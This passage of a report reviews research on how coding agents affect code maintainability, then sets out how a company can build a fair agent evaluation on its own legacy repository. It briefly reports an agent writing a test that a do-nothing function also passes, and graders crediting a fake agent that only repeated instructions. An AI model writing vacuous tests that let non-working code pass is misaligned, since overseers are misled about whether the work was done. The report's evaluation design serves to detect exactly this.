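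Density can fall even when the number of problems doesn't. A program with 30 smells in 10,000 lines has three per thousand. If an agent adds 1,000 clean lines, the density falls by about 9%, although all 30 smells remain. A fall in density is also compatible with the rise in cognitive complexity, because an agent can write convoluted functions without changing the overall design.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares 33,596 pull requests from five commercial agents with 4,027 from people in the same repositories, and follows each merged change for 90 days. On several measures of code quality and later maintenance, the agents differed more from each other than from people. An average for "AI code" can therefore hide large differences between agents, though some of these may arise because teams give different agents different kinds of work.

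### How much depends on the repository

*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) measures how much what happens to an agent's pull request depends on the repository. The main outcome is the time until a person or an automated rule merges or closes the pull request. If one repository resolves three pull requests after 1, 2 and 4 hours, and another takes 20, 40 and 80 hours, most of the variation is between the repositories. If waits in both ranged from minutes to days, most of the variation would be within them.

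Across 392 public repositories, 39% of the variation (on a logarithmic scale) was between repositories after Russo accounted for the agent, the size and type of the change, and the project's popularity, language and activity. Without one unusual repository, the share fell to 31%. The repositories' size and age explained almost none of the remaining differences.

Repositories also differed more in how they handled agents' pull requests than people's. In 280 repositories with enough pull requests of both kinds, the variance between repositories was 1.76 times as large for agents (95% confidence interval 1.41 to 2.18). Where waits last several hours, the typical wait in a repository one standard deviation slower than average is about 2.8 times as long as in an average repository for agents, and 2.2 times as long for people. Part of this difference may arise before review, because the size of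 agents' pull requests also varied more between repositories.

A company therefore can't expect an agent's average merge time elsewhere to hold in its own repository. Fast merging also isn't a sign of maintainable code, since some repositories may be fast because nobody looks at the changes. More than half of the merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes. In the matched repositories, 9.6% of resolved agent pull requests were merged within two minutes without any recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of human ones. Russo didn't measure code quality, so the study can't show whether agent pull requests are handled differently in messy repositories. It also covers only public projects with more than 100 stars, in the first seven months of 2025.

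### The records of one private company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed independent study of private code, follows one software company for 28 months. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company gave the researchers its records of AI use and 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, but took no part in the analysis. Several of the researchers also worked on the study of instruction files, so the two studies aren't fully independent of each other.

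Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The main estimate by He and colleagues is that AI use at its April 2026 level multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46. Two other methods gave average gains from adoption of only 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero, though He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

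Adoption raised the number of pull requests by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. These estimates come from a simpler model that probably overstates both effects, but the difference between them is statistically significant.

But old code isn't necessarily bad code. The older repositories include a large Ruby core that the company began in 2012, while the newer ones use TypeScript, Python and Go. Agents may be better at those languages, or the newer code may have better tests. The company also went from about 500 repositories to more than 1,000 during the study, so some of the gap could reflect a decision to build new products in new repositories. The result is consistent with agents struggling with old private code, but it can't show which property of that code causes the difficulty.

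Reviewers could not keep up with the number of pull requests, which tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

He and colleagues didn't find the usual warning signs. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature shortly after merging AI-written code. This is fairly good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is much weaker evidence about maintainability, because a duplicated function or a confusing design rarely leads anyone to undo a change within two weeks, and the study didn't measure complexity or duplication. The number of bug fixes per developer also grew faster than the number of new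 features (2.6 times against 2.1), but the researchers couldn't tell whether developers were clearing old faults or repairing new ones.

### Attempts to link gains to the state of the code

Researchers at Stanford have tried to measure useful output rather than count pull requests. Denisov-Blanch describes the method in *Will AI Replace Software Engineers* (2025). A panel of 10 to 15 experts rates code for quality, complexity and the time it would take to write, and a model trained to imitate them rates far more code than they could read. The model's ratings correlate with the panel's at more than 0.85. *Does AI Actually Boost Developer Productivity?* (2025), Denisov-Blanch's talk on company repositories, gives rework as the main reason for this approach. If an agent writes a faulty feature and then needs three more changes to repair it, a count of changes records four times the output of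 writing it correctly in one change.

According to CAST, a company that sells code-analysis software, the Stanford data show gains of up to 40% on simple tasks in new projects but only 0% to 10% on complex tasks in existing ones. Complex tasks might benefit less from AI even in a new project, so these figures don't isolate the effect of existing code.

TeamDay's *Stanford*, a second-hand summary of the research, reports a more direct link between cleaner codebases and larger gains, with an "R² correlation" of 0.40. This term is ambiguous because R² is the square of the correlation. Cleanliness accounts for 40% of the variation in gains if 0.40 is R², but 16% if it is the correlation. The teams with clean code may also have better tests and more careful reviewers, which could explain some of the gains. In Trivedi and Schmitt's experiment, which changed only the code, an agent passed about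 as many tests in messy repositories as in clean ones.

### Reports from companies with products to sell

DesignVerse, a start-up in Bucharest, tested coding agents on old company code, which benchmarks mostly leave out (Constantin, 2026, *‘Serious questions’ on AI coding drift as agents miss firms’ own code*). The 15 private codebases came from banking, aviation, defence and other industries. Each was 15 to 20 years old and more than a million lines long, and they were mostly in Ada, C++ or COBOL. Two widely used agents chose internal components in 55% to 59% of tasks. In the rest, they invented a component or used a public one where an internal one existed. DesignVerse's own system chose correctly 92% of the time.

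The second figure is partly promotional, because DesignVerse sells the system that won. That system also ran on a different model from the two agents and received relevant code and business documents before each request. The agents could read the whole repository but had no custom rules or company documents. DesignVerse's chief executive, Andrei Manolache, acknowledged that the test didn't compare the same model with and without this context, so it's unclear how much of the 92% came from the context.

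The lower figures are more interesting because an agent that writes its own date converter when the company already has one creates duplication that tests don't reveal. Reuse may be lower partly because models are trained on a great deal of text about public libraries and none about a bank's internal ones. But DesignVerse also had a reason to choose tasks that ordinary agents do badly. A high reuse rate also doesn't prove that the finished code worked.

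The debugging company Undo commissioned a survey from the research firm Coleman Parkes, which found that agents had sped up the writing of code but moved the bottleneck to debugging, understanding and maintaining it (InfoQ, *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates*, 2026). Undo sells software meant to solve this problem by recording a running program so that developers can trace a fault. In *Undo CTO*, its chief technology officer, Williamson, promotes such recordings as context for coding agents.

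The answers may still be true, and they fit the crowded review queues in He and colleagues' data. But a survey records what people believe, which can differ from activity records, as it did in the trial Butler and colleagues reported.

### Large rewrites and companies where AI writes most of the code

Infobae reported in October 2026 that, according to Anthropic's securities filing, Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Engineers there increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic could hardly have kept this up if the agent had made its code unworkable within weeks. But TechRadar's *Are we vibe coding our way to a new legacy crisis?*, an opinion piece from August 2026, cautions that Anthropic is an unusual company with exceptional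 engineers. Anthropic also makes the model, so its staff probably know better than most how to use it.

The amount of code is a poor measure of what a company gains. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and estimated that adopting three generations of AI tools raised their commits by 180% but their software releases by only 30%. It attributes the difference to steps that still depend on people, such as review. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* cites similar figures from CircleCI, a company that runs automated builds and tests. Activity rose by 59%, but the median team's activity on its main branch, the shared version of the code, fell by 7%, and the share of successful builds fell to 70.8%, the lowest in five years. Neither source measures how easy the code is to maintain, and Demirer and colleagues' data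 don't cover software that companies write for internal use.

Two rewrites show what agents can do under close direction. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. The project had about 535,000 lines, and one engineer supervising Claude completed the work in 11 days. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work with a team's support. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

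In a rewrite, unlike in much maintenance, the old program shows what the new one should do. Engineers can give both versions the same input and compare the results, and tests that run the program from outside still work when the language changes. Engineers can therefore check a huge amount of code that nobody has read in full. A company changing a payroll system that has no tests can make the same comparison for everything that should stay the same, but not for the part it wants to change.

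Less supervised projects have gone badly. Compare the Cloud's *AI coding generates a £10M question for enterprises* describes a case from SIG, a firm that assesses software quality, in which agents built an entire system in a week. The tokens cost €10 million to €15 million, and the code was nearly unmaintainable. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Horthy* (September 2026) reports that an experiment with unattended agents at Horthy's company, HumanLayer, also failed. Both firms have an interest in such stories, since SIG sells assessments and HumanLayer builds its business around keeping people involved.

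These failures and the two successful rewrites differ in much more than supervision, so comparing them can't show how much supervision an agent needs. The rewrites are also very recent. How much work they take to maintain will depend on how easily engineers and agents can change the new code over the next few years.

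## How to build an evaluation on a private or low-quality repository

A company can't learn from a public benchmark how well an agent would maintain the company's code, but it can build a small benchmark from its own past work. Suppose a company runs a fifteen-year-old invoicing program with few tests and almost no documentation, and its managers want to know whether an agent could take over routine maintenance.

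### The decision

Managers should first write down which decision the evaluation will inform and what result would change it, including a specific threshold. For example, they could let the agent prepare small repairs if reviewers accept its patches nearly as often as those of the company's own developers and the work takes at least a quarter less staff time. The decision also determines what to compare. Choosing between two agents requires running both on the same tasks, while deciding whether to use an agent at all requires comparing it with people.

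In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Stephanie Jarmak advises evaluators to choose, before running anything, the smallest difference that would change the decision. Otherwise, they can easily conclude after seeing the result that a difference of that size was the goal all along. The chosen difference also determines how many tasks the evaluation needs.

### A fair sample of the work

The tasks should be a random sample of what developers were asked to do over a recent period, including dull jobs such as changing a tax rate and unclear ones such as "March totals look wrong again". Someone picking tasks by hand will probably choose interesting problems with clean solutions.

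Merged pull requests are the easiest source of tasks. Jarmak has built a tool that turns them into tasks and uses the tests each change touched to check the result. Jarmak warns that this method over-represents well-tested code and misses work that left no merged change, such as abandoned attempts and some emergencies. It could therefore miss much of the difficult work in the invoicing program, so the company should also sample from its issue tracker and support requests.

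Tasks can also come from records of developers' sessions with coding assistants. *REAP* (2026) describes how one company built a benchmark from such sessions. Like many real requests, the developers' requests mention internal tools and earlier changes without explaining them. But filtering reduced tens of thousands of candidate changes to a few hundred tasks, which could easily alter the mix of work represented. The invoicing company should record what each filter removes and compare the remaining tasks with the original sample.

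Requirements also change while people work. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) groups sessions by goal to capture requirements that developers added after the first request. For 56 company tasks, the original developers approved most of the reconstructed descriptions. A complete description makes grading fairer, but it doesn't test whether the agent notices unclear requirements. For vague requests, evaluators could write answers to likely questions in advance and reveal each one only if the agent asks.

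### Preparing the repository

For each task, evaluators should restore the repository to its state just before the developers began work, along with the versions of outside libraries and a sample database from that time. They also need to remove the later history, where an agent could find the solution. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a Scale AI benchmark of maintenance work, deleted each project's history and started a new one. In a neglected repository, though, old change messages may be the only explanation of strange code, so it is better to make a fresh copy that contains only the history from before the task.

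Agents should not have access to later entries in the issue tracker or the company's internal pages, and they usually should not have internet access. Evaluators also need to keep the model version, instructions, permissions and limits constant.

The next step is to check that neither the code nor the tasks are public. Evaluators can search the web for distinctive function names and error messages, and ask whether contractors ever published parts of the program. They should also find out whether the company has sent the code to a model developer under terms that allowed training. Because no search can rule out every leak, they could also run Wu and colleagues' rare-word test on the model.

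The task description should not supply documentation that the repository lacks. If an evaluator spends a week finding out how an invoicing program rounds tax and then puts the rule in the task description, the model no longer has to do the hardest part of the job. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that inferring such requirements is hard, using PACE-Bench, the benchmark built from Alibaba's code. Models averaged 75.0 points out of 100 on tasks where less than a quarter of the grading criteria had to be inferred, and 56.8 where more than half did. The size of the code change had little relation to the score.

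An evaluation can't fairly require an agent to guess unstated requirements. For each one, the evaluators should note how a competent newcomer could discover it, such as by reading the code or old invoices, or by asking a colleague. If only a colleague knows, the agent must be able to ask. If nobody could find out, the evaluators should drop the requirement.

### Tests of behaviour, including present behaviour

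Tests should use the program as its users do. For example, a test could submit an invoice with three tax rates and check the total. To keep the tests from depending on details of the developers' own solution, evaluators can have someone who hasn't read that solution write them, and then run them on several correct and incorrect solutions.

In the invoicing program, nobody may know what the correct total is. Characterisation tests avoid this problem by recording what the program does now. In *Characterization Testing*, Feathers illustrates the method with a small Java function that seems to remove formatting tags from text. The programmer writes a test with a deliberately wrong expected answer, runs it, reads the actual answer in the failure message, and puts that answer in the test. The test then fails if anyone changes that behaviour.

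The recorded behaviour may be wrong. Given `<b>bold</b> text`, Feathers's function returns `boldtext`, because it skips a fixed number of characters after the slash in a closing tag and so drops the space when the tag's name is one letter long. A characterisation test would preserve this fault, and an agent that fixed it would fail the test. But changing the behaviour isn't necessarily safe. Feathers once fixed what looked like a bug, and users who depended on it complained.

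Evaluators therefore have to decide in advance which recorded results a task should change. *Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles* (2026) describes a tool called ORION that does something similar automatically, using the code change and its stated purpose to separate behaviour that should change from behaviour that should stay the same. Evaluators could run several thousand old invoices through the invoicing program before and after the agent's patch. If the task concerns only Swiss invoices, any difference in a French one needs an explanation.

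A test also has to fail when the code is broken. *empirical characterization testing* (2025) recommends breaking the code, checking that the test fails, and then restoring the code. Raghavendra and colleagues apply the same idea to tests written by agents, replacing the function under test with one that does nothing. In one task, GPT-5.4 wrote a test for a function that processes email. The test checked that messages the function had already seen stayed unchanged and that the function returned zero. The version that did nothing also returned zero and changed no messages, so the test still passed.

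Such recordings are useful but catch only some faults. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (Fujita, Tomizawa and colleagues, 2026) studied a common automated form that saves a program's output and reports any later difference. In public JavaScript projects, test suites caught about 1.3 times as many deliberately planted faults with these tests as without them, but the median project still caught only 36.5%. In a survey of 60 developers, 28.3% said large sets of results were hard to review, and 21.7% mentioned false alarms. The study doesn't measure agreement with experts. These tests can only detect a change, so a person still has to judge whether the change is right.

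### Rubrics written from the repository

A rubric is a checklist that a person or model uses to grade a patch. It can cover qualities that tests miss, and it doesn't require a working copy of the program. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026), an agent reads the repository as it was before the change and writes yes-or-no criteria, usually about ten, with weights from 1 to 3. A second model then reads the request, the patch and the criteria, and decides which criteria the patch meets. It can't run the code or see the weights.

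The score is the weighted share of criteria met, Σ*wᵢsᵢ* / Σ*wᵢ*, where *wᵢ* is a criterion's weight and *sᵢ* is 1 if the patch meets it and 0 if not. A hypothetical rubric for the Django username fault might give a weight of 3 to rejecting usernames that end in a line break, 2 to leaving the other permitted characters unchanged, and 1 to adding a test. A patch that meets only the first two would score 5/6, or 0.83.

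Gerek and colleagues compared the scores with test results for 7,291 patches from 15 agent systems on SWE-bench Verified. For a randomly chosen passing patch and failing patch from the same task, the passing patch scored higher about 83% of the time on average, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing. Ranking the systems by the average score of their failing patches alone gave almost the same order as ranking them by resolve rate, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

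The scores are less reliable for judging a single patch. Of the failing patches, 17.9% scored at least as high as the average passing patch. The average score difference between passing and failing patches was 0.48 for the weakest system but only 0.06 for the strongest. A company would normally test strong agents, and for those the rubric score is a weak predictor of whether a patch will pass. But some of the patches may have failed because of flawed tests. In one Django task, 13 of the 15 systems handled a reported crash sensibly, but the test required specific text that wasn't in the issue.

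The grading model also makes mistakes. It gave 0.943 to a patch with a syntax error that prevented the program from loading, which a simple syntax check could have caught. In another task, four patches made exactly the same change, but three scored 0.76 and the fourth scored 0.24. Scores for the same task varied about four times as much between newly written rubrics as between repeated gradings with one rubric. Evaluators should therefore write each rubric once, have maintainers correct it, and use it for every patch.

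Even the developers' own patches averaged only 0.81, and 47 of the 500 scored below 0.5, so a score of 0.8 doesn't by itself show how good a patch is. The method costs about 25 cents per rubric and half a cent per patch. But Gerek and colleagues tested it only on well-known public Python projects, which the models may have memorized. Before relying on it, the invoicing company should try it on the few parts of its program that have good tests and check whether the rubric scores agree with the test results.

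### Rubrics written by experts

SWE Atlas uses rubrics alongside tests. In its 70 refactoring tasks, an agent has to improve the structure of the code without changing its behaviour. The tests check the behaviour, and a rubric written by experienced engineers checks whether the agent finished the restructuring, for example by removing duplicates and the old code. Every model passed the tests on 60% to 80% of the tasks, but the share that met all the essential rubric criteria was roughly 15 to 40 points lower. This is direct evidence that tests alone overstate how well agents do this kind of maintenance.

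To check its grading, SWE Atlas (Raghavendra and colleagues) compared three models' decisions with people's on 200 rubric items. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Suppose two graders each pass 90 of 100 patches and make the same decision on 90 of the 100. If they graded independently at that pass rate, they would agree on about 82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. In SWE Atlas, kappa was 0.78 to 0.88, and the model chosen as the grader had the highest value.

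This is strong agreement, but it shows only that the model applies the criteria as people would, not that the criteria are good. Three experts independently reviewed each task, and Raghavendra and colleagues removed criteria that at least two of the experts considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive.

PACE-Bench reports 95.2% agreement between its automated grading and experts on 750 criteria, but the experts could see the automated decisions while they judged, which may have made them more likely to agree. The study's use of deliberately bad patches is easier to copy. Liu and colleagues submitted empty patches, unrelated changes, and patches with the expected function names but no working code. The first two kinds scored zero and the third scored 4 out of 100, while the developers' patches averaged 98. Jarmak ran a similar check on another benchmark with a fake agent that just repeated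 the instructions, and some of the graders gave it credit.

### Checking every task

Even careful task writers make mistakes, and OpenAI's July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro is a good model for finding them. An automated filter checked the description, tests and model attempts for each of the 731 public tasks and flagged 286. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one, AI agents investigated each task several times with access to its repository, and a researcher made the final judgement. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task. They formed their own opinion from the description, tests and reference patch before reading the automated analysis, and sent disagreements for further review.

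The review with AI agents found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, and the engineers found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken. It sorted the faults into four main types, which could all occur in the invoicing company's tasks:

- Overly strict tests require details that the description leaves open, such as a function called `recalculate_total`.
- Underspecified descriptions omit something that the tests check and that nobody could reasonably infer, such as rounding to the nearest five cents.
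- Low-coverage tests miss part of the request. A currency fix might pass although it works only for euros.
- Misleading descriptions point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

In 9.4% of all tasks, the engineers chose low coverage more often than any other fault. The figure was 4.1% in the review with AI agents, so a company that leaves the checking to agents could miss tests that are too easy to pass.

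The two reviews didn't cover the 445 tasks the filter hadn't flagged, so the share of broken tasks may be above 30%. A company should therefore also check a random sample of its unflagged tasks. Five reviewers for each of 80 tasks would mean 400 reviews, or 200 hours at half an hour each. A smaller company could use two engineers per task and ask a third when they disagree. Any company should decide which tasks to drop before it compares the agents, because removing tasks after seeing the scores could favour one agent.

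### Sequences, reviewers and staff time

To find out whether an agent makes its own later work harder, evaluators should also choose some sequences of past changes to the same part of the program. The agent should attempt each later task twice, once from the developers' code and once from its own, as in SWE-Maintain. Evaluators should keep running the tests from earlier tasks throughout. Three steps are enough to reveal broken behaviour, but ten or more would be a better test of slow structural decline. Some sequences could include a step in which the agent only cleans up the code.

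Maintainers should then review a sample of patches without knowing who wrote them. The sample should include human patches, as in METR's study, to show how strict the reviewers are. Hiding authorship is harder in a small company, where the maintainers may remember the original changes. Developers could write new patches for some tasks, and someone could put all the patches in the same format. Having two people review some of the same patches would show how much reviewers disagree. Each author, human or agent, should get one chance to respond to comments, as in a normal review.

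For every attempt, including rejected ones, evaluators should record the cost of the model, the elapsed time, and the minutes people spend writing the request, answering questions, reviewing and correcting. In a hypothetical case, a developer needs 75 minutes for a typical repair. An agent's attempt takes 45 minutes of staff time, and reviewers reject 40% of attempts, after which a developer does the repair by hand. The average staff time per repair is 45 + 0.4 × 75 = 75 minutes, so the agent saves no staff time even though reviewers accept most of its patches.

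### Real mess and artificial mess

The real invoicing program gives the most realistic score, but a low score wouldn't show whether the tangled code, the missing documentation or the difficult tasks caused it. To find out, evaluators need two versions of one repository that behave the same. They can start with a clean repository and damage a copy by duplicating logic, merging functions, deleting documentation or hiding most of the tests from the agent. Damaging one thing at a time shows how much each matters. The full set of tests, which the agent never sees, can check that both versions behave the same and grade the results.

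Mess that an evaluator adds to a repository is usually simpler than real mess. If an evaluator duplicates a tax calculation, the two copies are identical, so an agent can safely merge them. In a fifteen-year-old program, the copies may differ in ways that some customers depend on, which would make merging them unsafe.

Evaluators can also work in the other direction, by having engineers clean up a copy of the real program. The messy version is then completely realistic, but the cleanup is expensive, and the engineers have to discover unwritten rules as they work. If they record those rules in clearer names and comments, the clean version will have more information as well as better structure.

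The best compromise is probably to base the decision on the real repository and use damaged copies to investigate causes. Maintainers can help make the damage realistic by comparing it with the worst parts of their own code.

### Separating familiarity from code quality

To separate the effect of unfamiliar code from that of bad code, evaluators can use a two-by-two design. It has four versions of one public project, with the same tasks and hidden tests in each. The resolve rates in this table are invented:

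| | Clean | Messy |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | original project: 80% | damaged copy: 74% |
| Unfamiliar | renamed copy: 72% | renamed and damaged copy: 54% |

Each comparison answers a different question:

| Comparison | Drop in points | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar clean and familiar messy | 6 | effect of mess when the model knows the project |
| Unfamiliar clean and unfamiliar messy | 18 | effect of mess without that knowledge |
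| Familiar clean and unfamiliar clean | 8 | effect of unfamiliarity in clean code |
| Familiar messy and unfamiliar messy | 20 | effect of unfamiliarity in messy code |

The drop from the original project to the renamed and damaged copy is 26 points. Mess alone accounts for 6 and unfamiliarity alone for 8. The other 12 are a statistical interaction, meaning they appear only when the code is both messy and unfamiliar. This could happen if a model uses its memory of a famous project to make up for missing documentation. If so, experiments on damaged public code would underestimate the harm that bad code causes in a private repository.

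To avoid the problem with SchrodingerRepo's substitute names, evaluators should choose new names that describe the code as clearly as the old ones did. They should also rename a private or very new project as a control.

A company that only cares about its own program doesn't need all four versions. It can compare clean and messy versions of its private code to measure how mess affects a model that isn't familiar with the code.

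### How many tasks are enough

Small evaluations often can't settle the question they were built for. Suppose an agent attempts 80 tasks once in an original repository and once in an altered version, with these invented results:

| | Solved in altered version | Not solved in altered version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in original | 40 | 16 | 56 |
| Not solved in original | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| Total | 46 | 34 | 80 |

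The agent solves 70% of the tasks in the original version and 57.5% in the altered one, a gap of 12.5 points. Only the 22 tasks with different outcomes provide evidence about which version is harder. If the alteration made no difference, the agent would be equally likely to solve each of these tasks only in the original or only in the altered version.

The exact form of McNemar's test gives the probability that 22 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 16 to 6, in either direction. Of the 4,194,304 possible sequences, 110,056 contain six heads or fewer, and the same number contain six tails or fewer. The probability, or *p*-value, is therefore 2 × 110,056/4,194,304, or about 0.052, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

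Pairing the tasks gives a *p*-value of 0.052, whereas treating the results as two separate groups of 80 would give about 0.10. The result is still fragile, because the *p*-value would be 0.027 if the agent had solved one of the six tasks in the original version too. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to more than 20 points, so 0.052 doesn't mean that the versions are equally hard.

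If the rates in the table were true, an evaluation with 80 tasks would find a significant difference only about half the time. About 150 tasks would raise the chance to 80%. To detect a true gap of 5 points 80% of the time, the company would need nearly 900 tasks, assuming that the versions' outcomes differed on the same share of tasks. Detecting an interaction in the two-by-two design takes roughly twice as many tasks as detecting a simple difference of the same size, because an interaction combines the random variation of two differences.

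Running each task several times can reduce the number of tasks needed, since some of the 22 different outcomes would be due to chance. In Jarmak's five-task example, one configuration led another by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1. After three runs of each, the lead shrank to 0.0035, and the task that had shown the largest gain showed none. But repeated runs can't replace a varied sample. Tasks from one series of changes tend to succeed or fail together, so 80 of them provide less evidence than 80 unrelated tasks.

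The company could begin with 20 or 30 tasks to see how often outcomes differ, then calculate how many it needs. If it can't run enough tasks to detect the difference that matters, it should ask a narrower question or accept that the evaluation may not give an answer.

### Confidentiality and repeated use

A model that writes or applies rubrics receives private material, just as the agent's model does. The invoicing company needs a contract with each outside provider that limits storage and forbids training on its code. Alternatively, it can run an open model on its own machines, but the results then apply only to that model. Requests and test data may also contain passwords or customers' details. In PACE-Bench, Liu and colleagues removed personal identifiers from the development records, and the developers knew that their sessions were being recorded. Evaluators should replace private details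 with realistic ones that keep any unusual formatting, because an oddly formatted address may be what caused the fault.

A private task set can also leak through reuse, even if no model trains on it. Each time the team studies the failures, improves the agent's instructions and runs the same tasks again, it adapts the agent to those tasks. Jarmak recommends setting some tasks aside before this work begins and using them only for a planned final comparison. If the team then uses failures from that comparison to make further improvements, it needs new tasks for the next one. A company with an active program can collect them from its current work.

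### What others can learn from the score

Outsiders can't check a result on private code by running the tasks themselves. The company can make its claim more credible by publishing the procedure, the limits on each run, the mix of languages and task sizes, how many tasks it dropped, and how many the agent solved in both versions, only one, or neither. It could also run the same agent on a public set of tasks that anyone can repeat, and let an independent auditor inspect the private tasks under a confidentiality agreement.

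Even a well-audited score may not apply elsewhere. The tasks in *REAP* come from one company's shared repository, and the most common language is Hack, which few other companies use. Russo found that public repositories vary greatly in how they handle agents' pull requests, and private ones may vary just as much. Twenty tasks from each of ten companies would usually be more informative about private code in general than 200 from one. The invoicing company can still use its score for its own decision, but it should repeat the evaluation with new tasks when it changes the model or the harness.
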